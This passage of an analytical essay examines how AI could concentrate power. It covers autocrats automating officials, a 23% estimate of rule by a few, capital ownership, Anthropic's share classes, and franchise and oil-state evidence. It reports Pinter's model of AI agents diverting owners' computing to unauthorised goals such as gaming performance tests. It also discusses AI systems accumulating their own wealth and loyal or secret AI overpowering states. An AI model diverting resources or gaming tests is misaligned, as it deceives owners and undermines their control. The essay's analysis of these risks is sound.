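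Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, doubts that rulers could so easily stop depending on other people. Dictators usually have to choose between capable subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal ones, who govern badly. AI could monitor subordinates or replace them. A Chinese monitoring system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. But local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the people it monitored.

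A ruler who replaces officials with AI still needs engineers to maintain it. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier compare these engineers to Rome's Praetorian Guard, which protected emperors and sometimes chose new ones. The ruler cannot easily check the engineers' work, and they could delay a warning or alter what the system reports. Many autocracies would also have to rent AI from foreign companies. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut both models off for every customer until the US lifted the controls at the end of the month.

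This is a strong objection to the idea of a single all-powerful ruler in the near future. It is much less reassuring for the public, because a ruler who has to please a few hundred engineers can still ignore everyone else. The objection would weaken if AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky assumes it will not be able to for the foreseeable future, but mentions one prominent AI researcher who thinks it soon will.

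### The estimate of 23%

On 26 November 2026, the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson and Hadshar work, published a rare attempt to put numbers on these possibilities. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people ends up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives before 2100 and that alignment is solved, which here means that AI dependably does what its controllers intend.

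The figure combines the author's probability estimates for several routes. Routes involving presidents, prime ministers or dictators make up more than half of the total. The author gives the highest chances to an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes in which only company leaders take control add up to about 8%. The author rates these lower mainly because governments can notice when a company is growing dangerously strong and step in.

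The estimates come partly from direct guesses and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Breaking a guess into parts can reveal an overlooked step, but it adds no data. The result can also be very sensitive to the inputs. In a hypothetical route with four steps, if each step has a 60% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole route has a 13% chance. At 70% per step the chance is 24%, and at 80% it is 41%. Few people could say with confidence which of those three inputs was right. This is one of the reasons the author gives wide ranges, and the 23% should not be treated as a measurement.

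The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance of solved alignment if it came, would put the combined probability at about 10% (23% × 90% × 50%). The overall risk would be at least that high, because a few people might also take control with less capable or less reliable AI.

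The limit of 25 people is so strict that the 23% would not include a world run by 10,000 owners and officials in which the other eight billion people had lost their decision rights. The estimate therefore does not measure the risk from the intelligence curse, which could easily end in a larger ruling class. It is also hard to compare with Davidson's factor of ten, because Davidson's notes do not limit the number of rulers.

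The main routes differ in who takes control, and several of them could happen either slowly or suddenly:

| Route | Slow version | Sudden version |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies | Its economy and army outgrow theirs over decades | It gains a decisive weapon within months |
| An elected leader joins with an AI company | The leader wins several elections with the company's help and weakens the courts | AI loyal to the leader takes over the army |
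| A company leader takes control alone | Governments come to rely on the company for advice and revenue | The company uses secret AI systems to overpower the state |

An autocrat who already rules at home needs no coup there, so a fast-growing economy might be enough. Slow and sudden routes to power can also combine. 80,000 Hours lists power grabs, economic forces and interference with what people know as three causes that could strengthen one another. For instance, a rich group can buy political influence and prepare a coup, and people who rely on that group's AI for their news may not notice. Reducing the danger would therefore require watching ownership and public debate as well as the loyalty of military systems.

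### What an ordinary citizen would notice

The couple who lost their jobs to AI might see little difference between a few people holding power and no people holding it. They would still receive their payment and vote every few years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes elections won by whichever candidate makes the most attractive material offers. People go along with it because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. If AI systems made those decisions instead, the couple might see the same candidates and the same offers.

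In both cases they would have no leverage over a government that no longer needed them, so they could suffer a persistent loss of choice whoever was in charge.

The couple's prospects might differ a good deal, however, depending on whether a few people or AI systems held power. Human rulers need breathable air, food and a habitable planet, so they would have selfish reasons to protect some of the things the couple also need. AI systems with no such needs might use up the land and energy that people depend on. A few human rulers would therefore probably pose less risk of absolute disempowerment than indifferent AI would. But they could also be crueller, because a human ruler might persecute the couple for their religion or for an insult, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do.

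Writers disagree on how bad rule by a few would be. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats it as comparable in importance to a takeover by AI, and Davidson has argued elsewhere that rule by one human could be even worse. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is guardedly optimistic. It argues that people tend to improve in good circumstances, and that a person with almost unlimited power and knowledge would have the best circumstances possible. The claim that circumstances improve people is somewhat plausible, since fear and scarcity do make people behave worse. But past absolute rulers were also rich and comfortable, and many behaved terribly. A ruler with perfectly obedient AI might not have to fear rivals as they did, but that fear also restrained some of them.

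The two outcomes also give different people a reason to resist. Davidson argues that if all humans were about to lose everything, even the most powerful would want to prevent it, and a gradual process would give them time to learn how. If a few people keep power, they are the ones best placed to restore everyone else's influence, but they also have the most to lose by doing so.

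## Whether owning wealth keeps people in control

If AI took over all paid work, income would go to whoever owned the machines. Davidson expects some humans to stay in charge partly for this reason. Ownership could protect most people this way only if they owned enough to live on.

### Who could live on capital

Most people own very little. The *World Inequality Report 2026* (Chancel et al.) estimates that the richest tenth of adults hold about three quarters of the world's private wealth and the poorest half about 2%. In the United States, the poorer half of households held about 2.5% of household wealth and about 1% of shares and mutual funds in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve.

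If all American income were distributed in proportion to wealth, the poorer half of households would share 2.5% of it, and their average income would be about a twentieth of the national average. The economy would have to grow twentyfold before their average income reached today's national average, which would take 51 years at 6% a year. Their actual share would be even smaller, because much of their wealth is in homes and cars, which pay no dividends.

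They might also lose what they had while they waited. A household with 50,000 in shares that loses its wages and needs 30,000 a year will have sold everything within two years, even if the shares return 10% a year. The buyers then collect the income from those shares. So without help from the state, only a minority could live on capital. It remains disputed whether that minority would stay in control, and whether everyone else would if a policy such as universal basic capital gave them a stake too.

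### Whether owners can keep up

Davidson thinks owners don't need to understand the new economy to profit from it. They could have AI invest for them, much as venture capital funds invest other people's money today. Davidson thinks this would fail only if the AI were fairly seriously misaligned.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, draws a less hopeful lesson from the decline of landed aristocracies during the Industrial Revolution, an example Duvenaud also uses. Aristocrats could have paid for the first factories and railways, but capital shifted from farmland to factories and canals, which earned more and could expand much faster. Owning most of today's assets may prepare people just as poorly for an economy built on computing power and AI systems.

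In theory, an aristocrat could have sold his land and bought a small share of every business. Many people now do something similar with index funds, which typically hold shares in hundreds of large companies. But these funds mostly cover established companies, while new ones account for most of the growth in a technological revolution. Some of the new companies also need little outside money. An industrialist could borrow enough for one mill and build the next from its profits, without selling shares to outsiders.

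Millidge also expects independent AI agents to build up their own wealth. Suppose the owner of a data centre rents out computing power at a price of 6. An agent that can earn 10 with it keeps 4. To take the whole 10, the owner would have to know what each agent would earn, and owners know least about new businesses. Feudal landlords had an easier task because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield.

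Even a small leak of this kind compounds. In a simple version of the argument, the economy grows at a yearly rate *g*, and the original owners keep a fraction *c* of the growth on their capital. AI systems take the rest and keep all the growth on what they have taken. Each year, the owners' share of total wealth then changes by a factor of

(1 + *cg*) / (1 + *g*).

The table shows how long it would take for their share to halve.

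| Growth of the economy | Owners keep 99% | Owners keep 90% | Owners keep 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2,380 years | 238 years | 47 years |
| 30% a year | 300 years | 30 years | 6 years |

Millidge thinks established owners have probably captured less than half of new value in the past. If they captured half and the economy grew fast, their wealth would double about every five years while their share of the total halved about every six. They would quickly lose relative power, but might be happy as they grew richer. Millidge is right that the original owners' share eventually shrinks if any new value goes to others, but the speed depends heavily on the amount. If only 1% of new value went to others, the decline would take centuries even in a very fast-growing economy.

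The industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also human. For humans as a whole to lose ground, AI systems would have to hold property themselves. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* pointed out that AI has no property rights today and asked why it would have the leverage to get them. Another commenter thought humans would probably keep most of the capital if alignment went well. It would be as if aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had that share of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer.

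If competition pushed AI wages down to running costs, as Davidson thinks it might, AI systems would also have nothing left to save. A critic answered that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. This seems true of companies, but an AI system could do the same for itself only if it could keep the profit. Millidge proposes preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and he sees little direct economic incentive to build them.

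Commenters on *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* disagreed about how the aristocrats fared. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and the many landowners who lost their estates to conquest, land reform or revolution. The history gives a fairly good reason to expect particular owners to lose their position, but a much weaker reason to expect humans to lose theirs to AI.

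### Property without a wage

Owners whose wealth keeps pace with the economy still need someone to enforce their claims. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in reply to Davidson that people who lived on income from property or taxes would rely more on the state. Davidson asked why they would, saying that property already depends entirely on the state.

Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses everything in a single theft can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. For example, a worker might earn 40,000 a year and have savings of 200,000, while an owner has no wage but gets 40,000 a year from assets worth a million. If a government confiscates everything they both own, the worker still has the wage and can rebuild the savings in 25 years by putting aside 8,000 a year, but the owner has no income left to save from. If the risk of confiscation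 is 0.5% a year, the owner has about a 22% chance of being ruined within 50 years, while the worker has the same chance of a severe setback.

This answers Davidson's question well for a total loss but less well for a partial one, since an owner who lost half would still have 20,000 a year and could slowly recover. Rich owners can also spread their assets across several countries, which an ordinary household would find harder. Davidson accepts that people who live on transfers would depend more on the state, but says many people will own capital and won't need transfers, though on current figures most people would need them.

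Duvenaud's point holds even if the state protects property as reliably as it does now, because the same small risk of losing it is worse for someone who can't start again. Whether a state would still have a reason to protect property is a separate question.

### Income in the owner's name

Owners can also lose control of an asset and still receive income from it. Kulveit gives the example of the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name, but the Crown Estate, a large holding of land and seabed, is a closer parallel to capital income. It belongs to the King in right of the Crown, but he can't sell or manage it. Its profits of about £1.1 billion in 2024–25 went to the Treasury. The government pays him a grant based on the estate's profits, and in 2025–26 the grant was £132 million. The arrangement goes back to 1760, when George III gave up the estate's income in exchange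 for a fixed yearly sum.

George III made that bargain peacefully, but he knew what had happened to Charles I and James II. The commenter who cited those kings against the analogy added that violence still mattered afterwards. American colonists won their independence in a war that began over British taxes, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. British monarchs then gave up most of their remaining powers peacefully and kept their castles and their lives.

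If the commenter is right, owners of capital might likewise give up control for a comfortable income once they have seen what happens to owners who refuse. Something such as an AI system, a foreign power or their own government would first have to pose a credible threat to them.

The same commenter suspected that persuasion also played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and they sometimes convinced the kings and nobles who read them that kings and nobles should have less power. AI that wrote most of what owners read might have a similar effect. But Voltaire found readers at court partly because few royalists were as witty, and wit may not be scarce in the future. The commenter thought groups that wanted humans to keep control could produce equally engaging material even if they paid for only 1% of the AI writers.

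### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

Duvenaud had a more practical objection to the idea that AI could invest for everyone. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Another commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would make the humans who were allowed to invest richer than other humans without helping AI overtake humans.

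That barrier no longer applies to Anthropic. In November 2026, the company completed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone in the United States with an ordinary brokerage account can now own part of a leading AI company.

However, the public could buy shares only after much of the company's growth had already happened. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Someone who bought at that price would need the company to be worth at least $17.5 trillion to make ten times their money. This fits Millidge's argument that ordinary investors miss much of the growth in new industries, though in this case other humans captured that growth.

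The new shareholders also have very little control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's five classes of shares in detail.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% |
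| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | On a few limited matters |

If every public shareholder voted against the co-founders, the public shareholders would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. They could decide a vote only if the co-founders failed to reach a majority among themselves, because the company would then divide the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Anthropic warned investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

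The people in charge of the company can also have control over it without owning much of it. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg reports that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. The trustees who choose most of the directors have no claim on the profits.

Before the offering, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from shareholder pressure. There is a decent case for this, since shareholders might push the company to take risks for quick profits, and if votes were proportional to money invested, rich people and large funds would cast most of them anyway. Anthropic says in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it intends the trust to be independent, with trustees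 who have no financial interest in the business. Such trustees may well serve the public better than shareholders would. But public shareholders don't choose the trustees, so buying Anthropic shares gives them almost no influence over AI.

Shareholders keep some rights, including the right to sell their shares. In a listed public benefit corporation, Delaware law also lets shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of stock sue if the directors neglect their duty to balance profit against the public interest. A small investor would need many others to join the suit.

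Anthropic's arrangement is an unusually elaborate version of a common one. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Investors have had little financial reason to object. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class have trailed slightly. People who buy shares for the income may be happy to give up votes.

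### When AI agents allocate the owners' capital

Controlling a company's votes is less useful if nobody at the company can control what its AI does. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this problem. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives Pinter's own views.

In the model, the owner of a firm hands an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to something the owner did not authorise. For example, it might use the capacity to pass performance tests without writing software that does what customers need. The owner keeps formal authority and knows what the agent wants, but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity or undo its choice afterwards. The agent maximises

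*m*Π(*a*) + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Π is the firm's expected profit, and *m* is the fraction of it that people can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The second term is the agent's score from diversion. A larger *ψ* means the agent puts more weight on that score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the benefit of further diversion shrinks.

Market prices limit how much capacity the agent diverts, because it also values profit. When agents across the economy divert capacity, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful computing is then scarcer and labour is cheaper, so the agents give up more profit with each further unit they divert. With the numbers in Pinter's main illustration, halving the useful capacity makes the next unit about 74% more valuable.

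Shared risk weakens this restraint. If all agents together divert an amount *X*, the chance of a disaster that hits every firm is

*q* = 1 − *e*^(−*ξX*),

where *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. The disaster destroys part of everyone's income but leaves the agents' scores untouched. A higher *q* therefore lowers *m*, which makes useful work less attractive than diversion, so agents divert more and raise *q* again. Each owner ignores this effect, since one firm's diversion hardly changes the total.

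The same economy can then have two very different outcomes. In Pinter's illustration, a disaster would destroy 99% of output. If agents expect little diversion, they divert about 3% of capacity and the chance of disaster is about 14%, but if they expect a lot, they divert about 87% and disaster is almost certain. Human owners have the same legal rights in both cases. Pinter chose these numbers to show that both outcomes are possible, not to forecast either.

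Pinter's central case is much milder. Agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, the yearly chance of a shared disaster is 0.1% to 1.3%, and there is no second outcome with high diversion. Shared risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

The parameters behind these figures are estimates, not measurements. Pinter asked four AI models, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, to assess 10,000 hypothetical software firms, and collected three answers from each. The models estimated how much agents would divert without shared risk, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive it. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion is largely an input to the exercise. The calculation adds only that shared risk would make little difference if the estimates were right. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance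 of disaster came out at about 68% and 83%.

The mechanism is more informative than the numbers, but it relies on assumptions that may not last. An agent that did not value its owner's profit would have no reason to respond to prices. In the basic version, wages are the only price that adjusts, so the restraint would weaken as firms needed fewer workers. The model also assumes that all wages and dividends go to humans, which leaves out Millidge's worry that AI systems could keep some of the money.

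Owners could pay to check what their agents do. Pinter finds that people would be better off if all firms moved a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. The firms would have to act together, because each pays for its own checks while everyone benefits from the lower risk.

### What people can decide under different arrangements

Two policies that pay people the same amount can give them very different rights to make decisions. Cash lets the couple who lost their jobs choose what to buy. Shares also give them an asset they can sell, and may let them vote on company decisions.

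*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes an arrangement that doesn't depend on owning part of an AI company. Journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would pool the information they produce, and an organisation they trusted would negotiate with AI companies over which uses to allow, what the companies must report, and payment.

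People have to bargain together because information is easy to copy and replace. Suppose the reporting of 1,000 local newspapers is worth 100 million a year to an AI company. If one paper withholds its articles, the company loses only 10,000, because the other papers cover much of the same news. The papers could get at most 10 million in total by bargaining separately, but together they could ask for up to 100 million, or refuse a use they all opposed.

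| What people receive | What they can decide | What they cannot decide | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payment | How to spend it | How companies use AI | The government stops paying or attaches conditions |
| Shares without votes | How to spend the income, and whether to hold or sell | Who runs the company | A government confiscates the shares, or the holders have to sell |
| Shares with votes | The same, and who sits on the board if they have enough votes | Anything on which larger holders outvote them | As above, or the company issues shares with stronger votes |
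| Collective bargaining over information | Which new uses of their information to allow, and on what terms | How companies use what they already have | AI companies stop needing new information from people |

Shares with votes look like the best of the three financial options, but people with more money usually get more votes. With wealth as unequal as it is now, rich people would cast most of them. A government could give everyone an equal stake, as under universal basic capital, but this would spread influence only if the votes were enough to affect decisions. For example, if every adult in the United States held the same number of Anthropic's Class A shares, the co-founders could still outvote all of them.

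Bargaining over information would give even people who own no shares a say in what AI companies do. But competitors who agree on terms of sale may break competition law. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state that such coalitions are legal, though they concede that workers acting together could also form a harmful cartel. Members would also have to control their negotiators, which may be no easier than controlling a pension fund.

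The proposal's strength is that people would have something to withhold. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI companies need a steady supply of new information from people and that their systems could get worse without it. This is plausible for local news, medical records and other facts that someone has to collect. But if AI systems learned to gather such information themselves, the coalition would lose its leverage just as workers would, so its members would do best to negotiate lasting terms while AI companies still need them.

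## Whether governments answer to citizens whose labour they do not need

If people negotiate terms while governments or AI companies still need their labour, those terms have to hold after the need ends, when the stronger side could save money by breaking them. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise of future transfers is not credible if whoever makes it will later have no reason to keep it. This problem could turn a harm that money can fix into a loss of political rights.

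As long as their yearly payment arrives, the couple who lost their jobs to AI have suffered at most a normal-state harm. If a later government wants to cut the payment, they can still vote for the opposition and join protests. If enough people do so, the government can back down, or it can protect itself from voters by striking people off the electoral register, closing hostile news outlets or ignoring the election result. Attacking elections has usually been risky, because workers could shut the country down and soldiers might refuse to help. If AI removed those risks, a dispute over money could end with the couple losing their say in everything else as well.

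### Why elites extended the vote

In nineteenth-century Europe, rich people who controlled the government gave the vote to poorer people, who then taxed them. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites did this to prevent revolution, and that they had to offer votes because nobody would have believed a promise of money. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, partly for this work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the prize, concludes from their theory that societies sometimes end up with institutions that are bad for overall welfare.

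Their model has a small rich elite, which holds power at first, and a poor majority. In any given year the poor have a chance *q* of being able to revolt successfully, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war. When they can, the elite chooses whether to pay transfers, extend the vote or do neither, and the poor then decide whether to revolt. The elite would lose everything in a revolt, but it would destroy part of the country's wealth, so the poor will accept a good enough offer. If they get the vote, they set the taxes from then on.

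Taxes have a ceiling, because above a certain rate the rich move their capital into activities the state cannot tax. Let *T* be the most that a poor person can gain from taxes and transfers in a year. In a democracy the poor receive *T* every year. Under the elite they receive it only in years of threat, since an elite that feels safe has no reason to pay. If each year counts *β* times as much as the year before, the elite's best offer is worth less than democracy by

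*β*(1 − *q*)*T* / (1 − *β*).

If the elite pays the poor only when they threaten revolt, the poor receive nothing in quiet years, and the total value of those missing payments grows as threats become rarer. Once threats are rare enough, even the largest payment the elite can make during a crisis will not prevent a revolt, so the elite has to extend the vote. Democracy costs the elite more than occasional transfers would, but the poor trust it because they will still control taxes after the crisis has passed.

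This implies, oddly, that well-organised workers may be less likely to win political power. If they can threaten the elite every year, they can expect regular payments and have less need of political power to secure them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party in the late nineteenth century, built a welfare state while its old rulers stayed in control. German men could vote for a national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers.

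The line between cases where the elite offers transfers and cases where it extends the vote is less clean than the original paper suggests. Near the line, the poor may accept a payment today because they expect to gain the vote in the next crisis, which gives the elite a reason to delay extending it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) amended the paper in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that amendment. The basic mechanism does not depend on exactly where the line falls.

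### A simplified example

The figures below are invented and ignore discounting. A revolt would be worth 20 a year to citizens. Elites can pay them up to 50 in a year when revolt is a threat and pay nothing in other years.

If threats come in half of all years, transfers can average 25 a year. That is more than a revolt would bring, so citizens accept the payments and elites keep power. If threats come in only a fifth of years, transfers average at most 10, and elites have to share the vote, which lets citizens take 50 every year.

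| Situation | Value of revolt to citizens | Years with a threat | Most that transfers can average | What elites have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent unrest | 20 | Half | 25 | Pay transfers |
| Rare unrest | 20 | A fifth | 10 | Share the vote |
| Rare unrest, stronger policing | 8 | A fifth | 10 | Pay transfers |
| Automated policing that always works | 0 | None that matter | 0 | Nothing |

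As policing improves, elites first stop needing to share the vote with citizens and later stop needing to pay them. In between, elites still make payments, so an observer could easily miss that citizens have already lost most of their bargaining power.

AI could affect unrest in several ways, not all of which favour elites. Armed robots would help elites by lowering the value of a revolt. Surveillance that made unrest rarer but no less dangerous could move a country from the first row of the table to the second, where elites have to share the vote. AI could also raise the value of a revolt, because there would be more machines to seize. If a successful revolt were worth 60, even democracy, at 50 a year, would not prevent one.

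Elites can sometimes avoid sharing power by handing over assets. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared communism. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the new owners could then prosper without further transfers, so unrest stayed weak and neither country became democratic until much later. Universal basic capital might similarly leave people in a dictatorship comfortable but without votes.

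### How well the history fits

The British reform of 1867 fits fairly well with the idea that governments extend the vote under threat of unrest. Parliament had shown little interest in reform during the 1850s, but a sharp recession and riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the 1867 act, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Sweden and Germany became full democracies around the end of the First World War, when there was revolution in nearby Russia and German army units were in revolt.

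The earlier reform of 1832 is a more doubtful example. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, on the need to prevent revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in “Why did the West extend the franchise?”*, argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make other errors in presenting the evidence. Even if they read Grey correctly, the 1832 act would be weak evidence about power for the poor, because it left the great majority of British people without a vote.

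Imperial Russia provides a sharper test of the model. In the 1860s, the Tsar's government created local assemblies and gave peasants some of the seats. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, found that peasants got less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often in the preceding years. This supports the model's least intuitive prediction, since most other theories predict the opposite. Records of peasant unrest are unreliable, which the researchers partly addressed by using each district's history of serfdom to predict unrest. However, later redistribution did not match the commitment mechanism, so rulers may have responded to unrest roughly as the model predicts but for some other reason.

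The vote may also secure money for citizens less reliably than the model assumes. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) finds that democracies collect more tax, but it finds no robust effect on inequality. This may be because rich people can capture a democracy, or because middle-class voters direct spending to themselves.

### What the model leaves out

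The model explains why elites grant the vote but assumes that they can never take it back. This is its most important gap when applied to AI, because many countries already have elections. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have the vote and political parties have formed. The last row of the table therefore doesn't imply that an existing democracy would collapse as soon as revolt became hopeless. Elites would have a reason to end it, since they would save 50 a year, but they would also need the power to do so.

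France shows that the vote can be fragile when it is new. Revolutionaries won it for all men in 1848. Two years later, with the revolution over, the legislature took it away from 2.8 million of them, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup. He restored the vote to all men, but his officials managed the elections. French voters regained real power only after Prussia defeated his army in 1870. A democracy that has lasted a century is much better established, but its defenders must still be able to stop soldiers, police or machines from overriding it.

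The model also leaves out beliefs about what is right. British women won the vote in 1918 and 1928 without posing a serious threat of revolution, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this mostly to changing attitudes. They doubt that attitudes explain votes for poor men, because the same Enlightenment ideas circulated across Europe long before Germany and Sweden reformed. But women's suffrage is a counterexample to the idea that people get political rights only by posing a threat. Many politicians, judges and officials today would refuse to cancel an election even if they could do so safely.

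Elites in the model all want the same thing, but real elites compete. A party that draws its support from people without jobs would lose office if those people lost the vote, so it has a selfish reason to defend their right to vote. Competition between parties may do more to protect existing voting rights than it did to bring them about. Britain's Conservatives, for example, extended the vote in 1867 and lost the next election. Competition would stop protecting the vote if the main parties could agree to divide power between themselves, or if winning elections no longer brought power.

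The model does not include strikes. Citizens' influence comes entirely from the threat of revolt, so losing their jobs would not by itself change that influence. Work still matters indirectly, because factories, mines and docks bring together people with the same grievances. Unemployed people scattered across a country may find it harder to organise, although they would have more time to try. Most importantly, the state needs people to work as its soldiers and police.

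### Evidence from oil states

Rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resource income, are the closest existing parallel to a state funded by AI. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil revenue makes countries less democratic.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a 0 to 10 democracy scale five years later. He used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's earlier score. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm products did not, perhaps because farming employs many more people and brings the state less money.

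Ross also tested several explanations for oil's effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies became more democratic, though this effect faded within two or three years. Controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, compared with 7% for government spending and 6% for military spending. These results fit the theory of the rentier state, but they leave most of the effect of oil unexplained.

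Oil countries may also differ from others in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, and these differences, rather than oil, may make them less democratic. When Ross accounted for such differences by comparing each country only with itself at other times, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their 2011 study on this kind of comparison, using data that went back to 1800. Their main test covered 163 countries. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic, and some sign of the opposite. They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in eight of these countries and rise in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

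In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found an effect that begins around 1980. They point out that before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil produced in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, nationalisation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

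Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil-rich countries. Many oil-rich countries also became somewhat more democratic, which is why oil looked harmless to Haber and Menaldo when they examined each country's history individually. Judging whether oil held these countries back requires comparing them with countries that had little oil.

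Lall (2017) supports this reading. Many countries' records are incomplete, and researchers often drop them. When Lall estimated the missing values instead, the data showed that oil had a negative effect, but only after the nationalisations of the 1970s.

Oil income makes countries less democratic, but the effect is probably modest. In one of Andersen and Ross's preferred estimates, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect starts in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts in 1984. They calculate that oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy scores within oil-producing countries in the later period.

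Latin America is an exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that its oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise. He argues that a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, so the rich have less to fear from giving the poor a vote. But if AI revenue came from taxing the rich people who own the AI, they would have as much reason to fear voters as nineteenth-century landowners did.

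Oil did little visible harm to democracy until governments, rather than private companies, began collecting most of the profits. Most plans for sharing the gains from AI would also have governments collect the money, so they could carry a similar risk.

### Norway and Kuwait

Norway was already a democracy when companies discovered its first large oil field in 1969. It had had a constitution since 1814 and had given all adults the vote by 1913. Ross notes that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Andersen and Ross cite later studies which find that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no effect, on average, on existing democracies. These findings are the best evidence for the view that voters will keep control of a state funded by AI.

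Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large flow of resource income, but not whether one would survive if its citizens' work became worthless. Norway continued to need its citizens' labour. Fuel exports equalled about 13% of its economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait. The government went on taxing wages, and nearly everyone of working age still had a job.

Kuwait comes closer to that situation. Most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state, and foreigners do most of the other work. Citizens live well and have elected a parliament since 1963, but the ruling family has suspended it several times. The most recent suspension began in 2024 and may last up to four years. After Iraq invaded in 1990 and the rulers fled abroad, they promised to restore the parliament, and they held elections in 1992. They made the promise when they badly needed their citizens' support, as the franchise model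 would predict. But the emir never depended on winning elections, so Kuwait is a better guide to how an autocracy treats a parliament than to how a full democracy would end.

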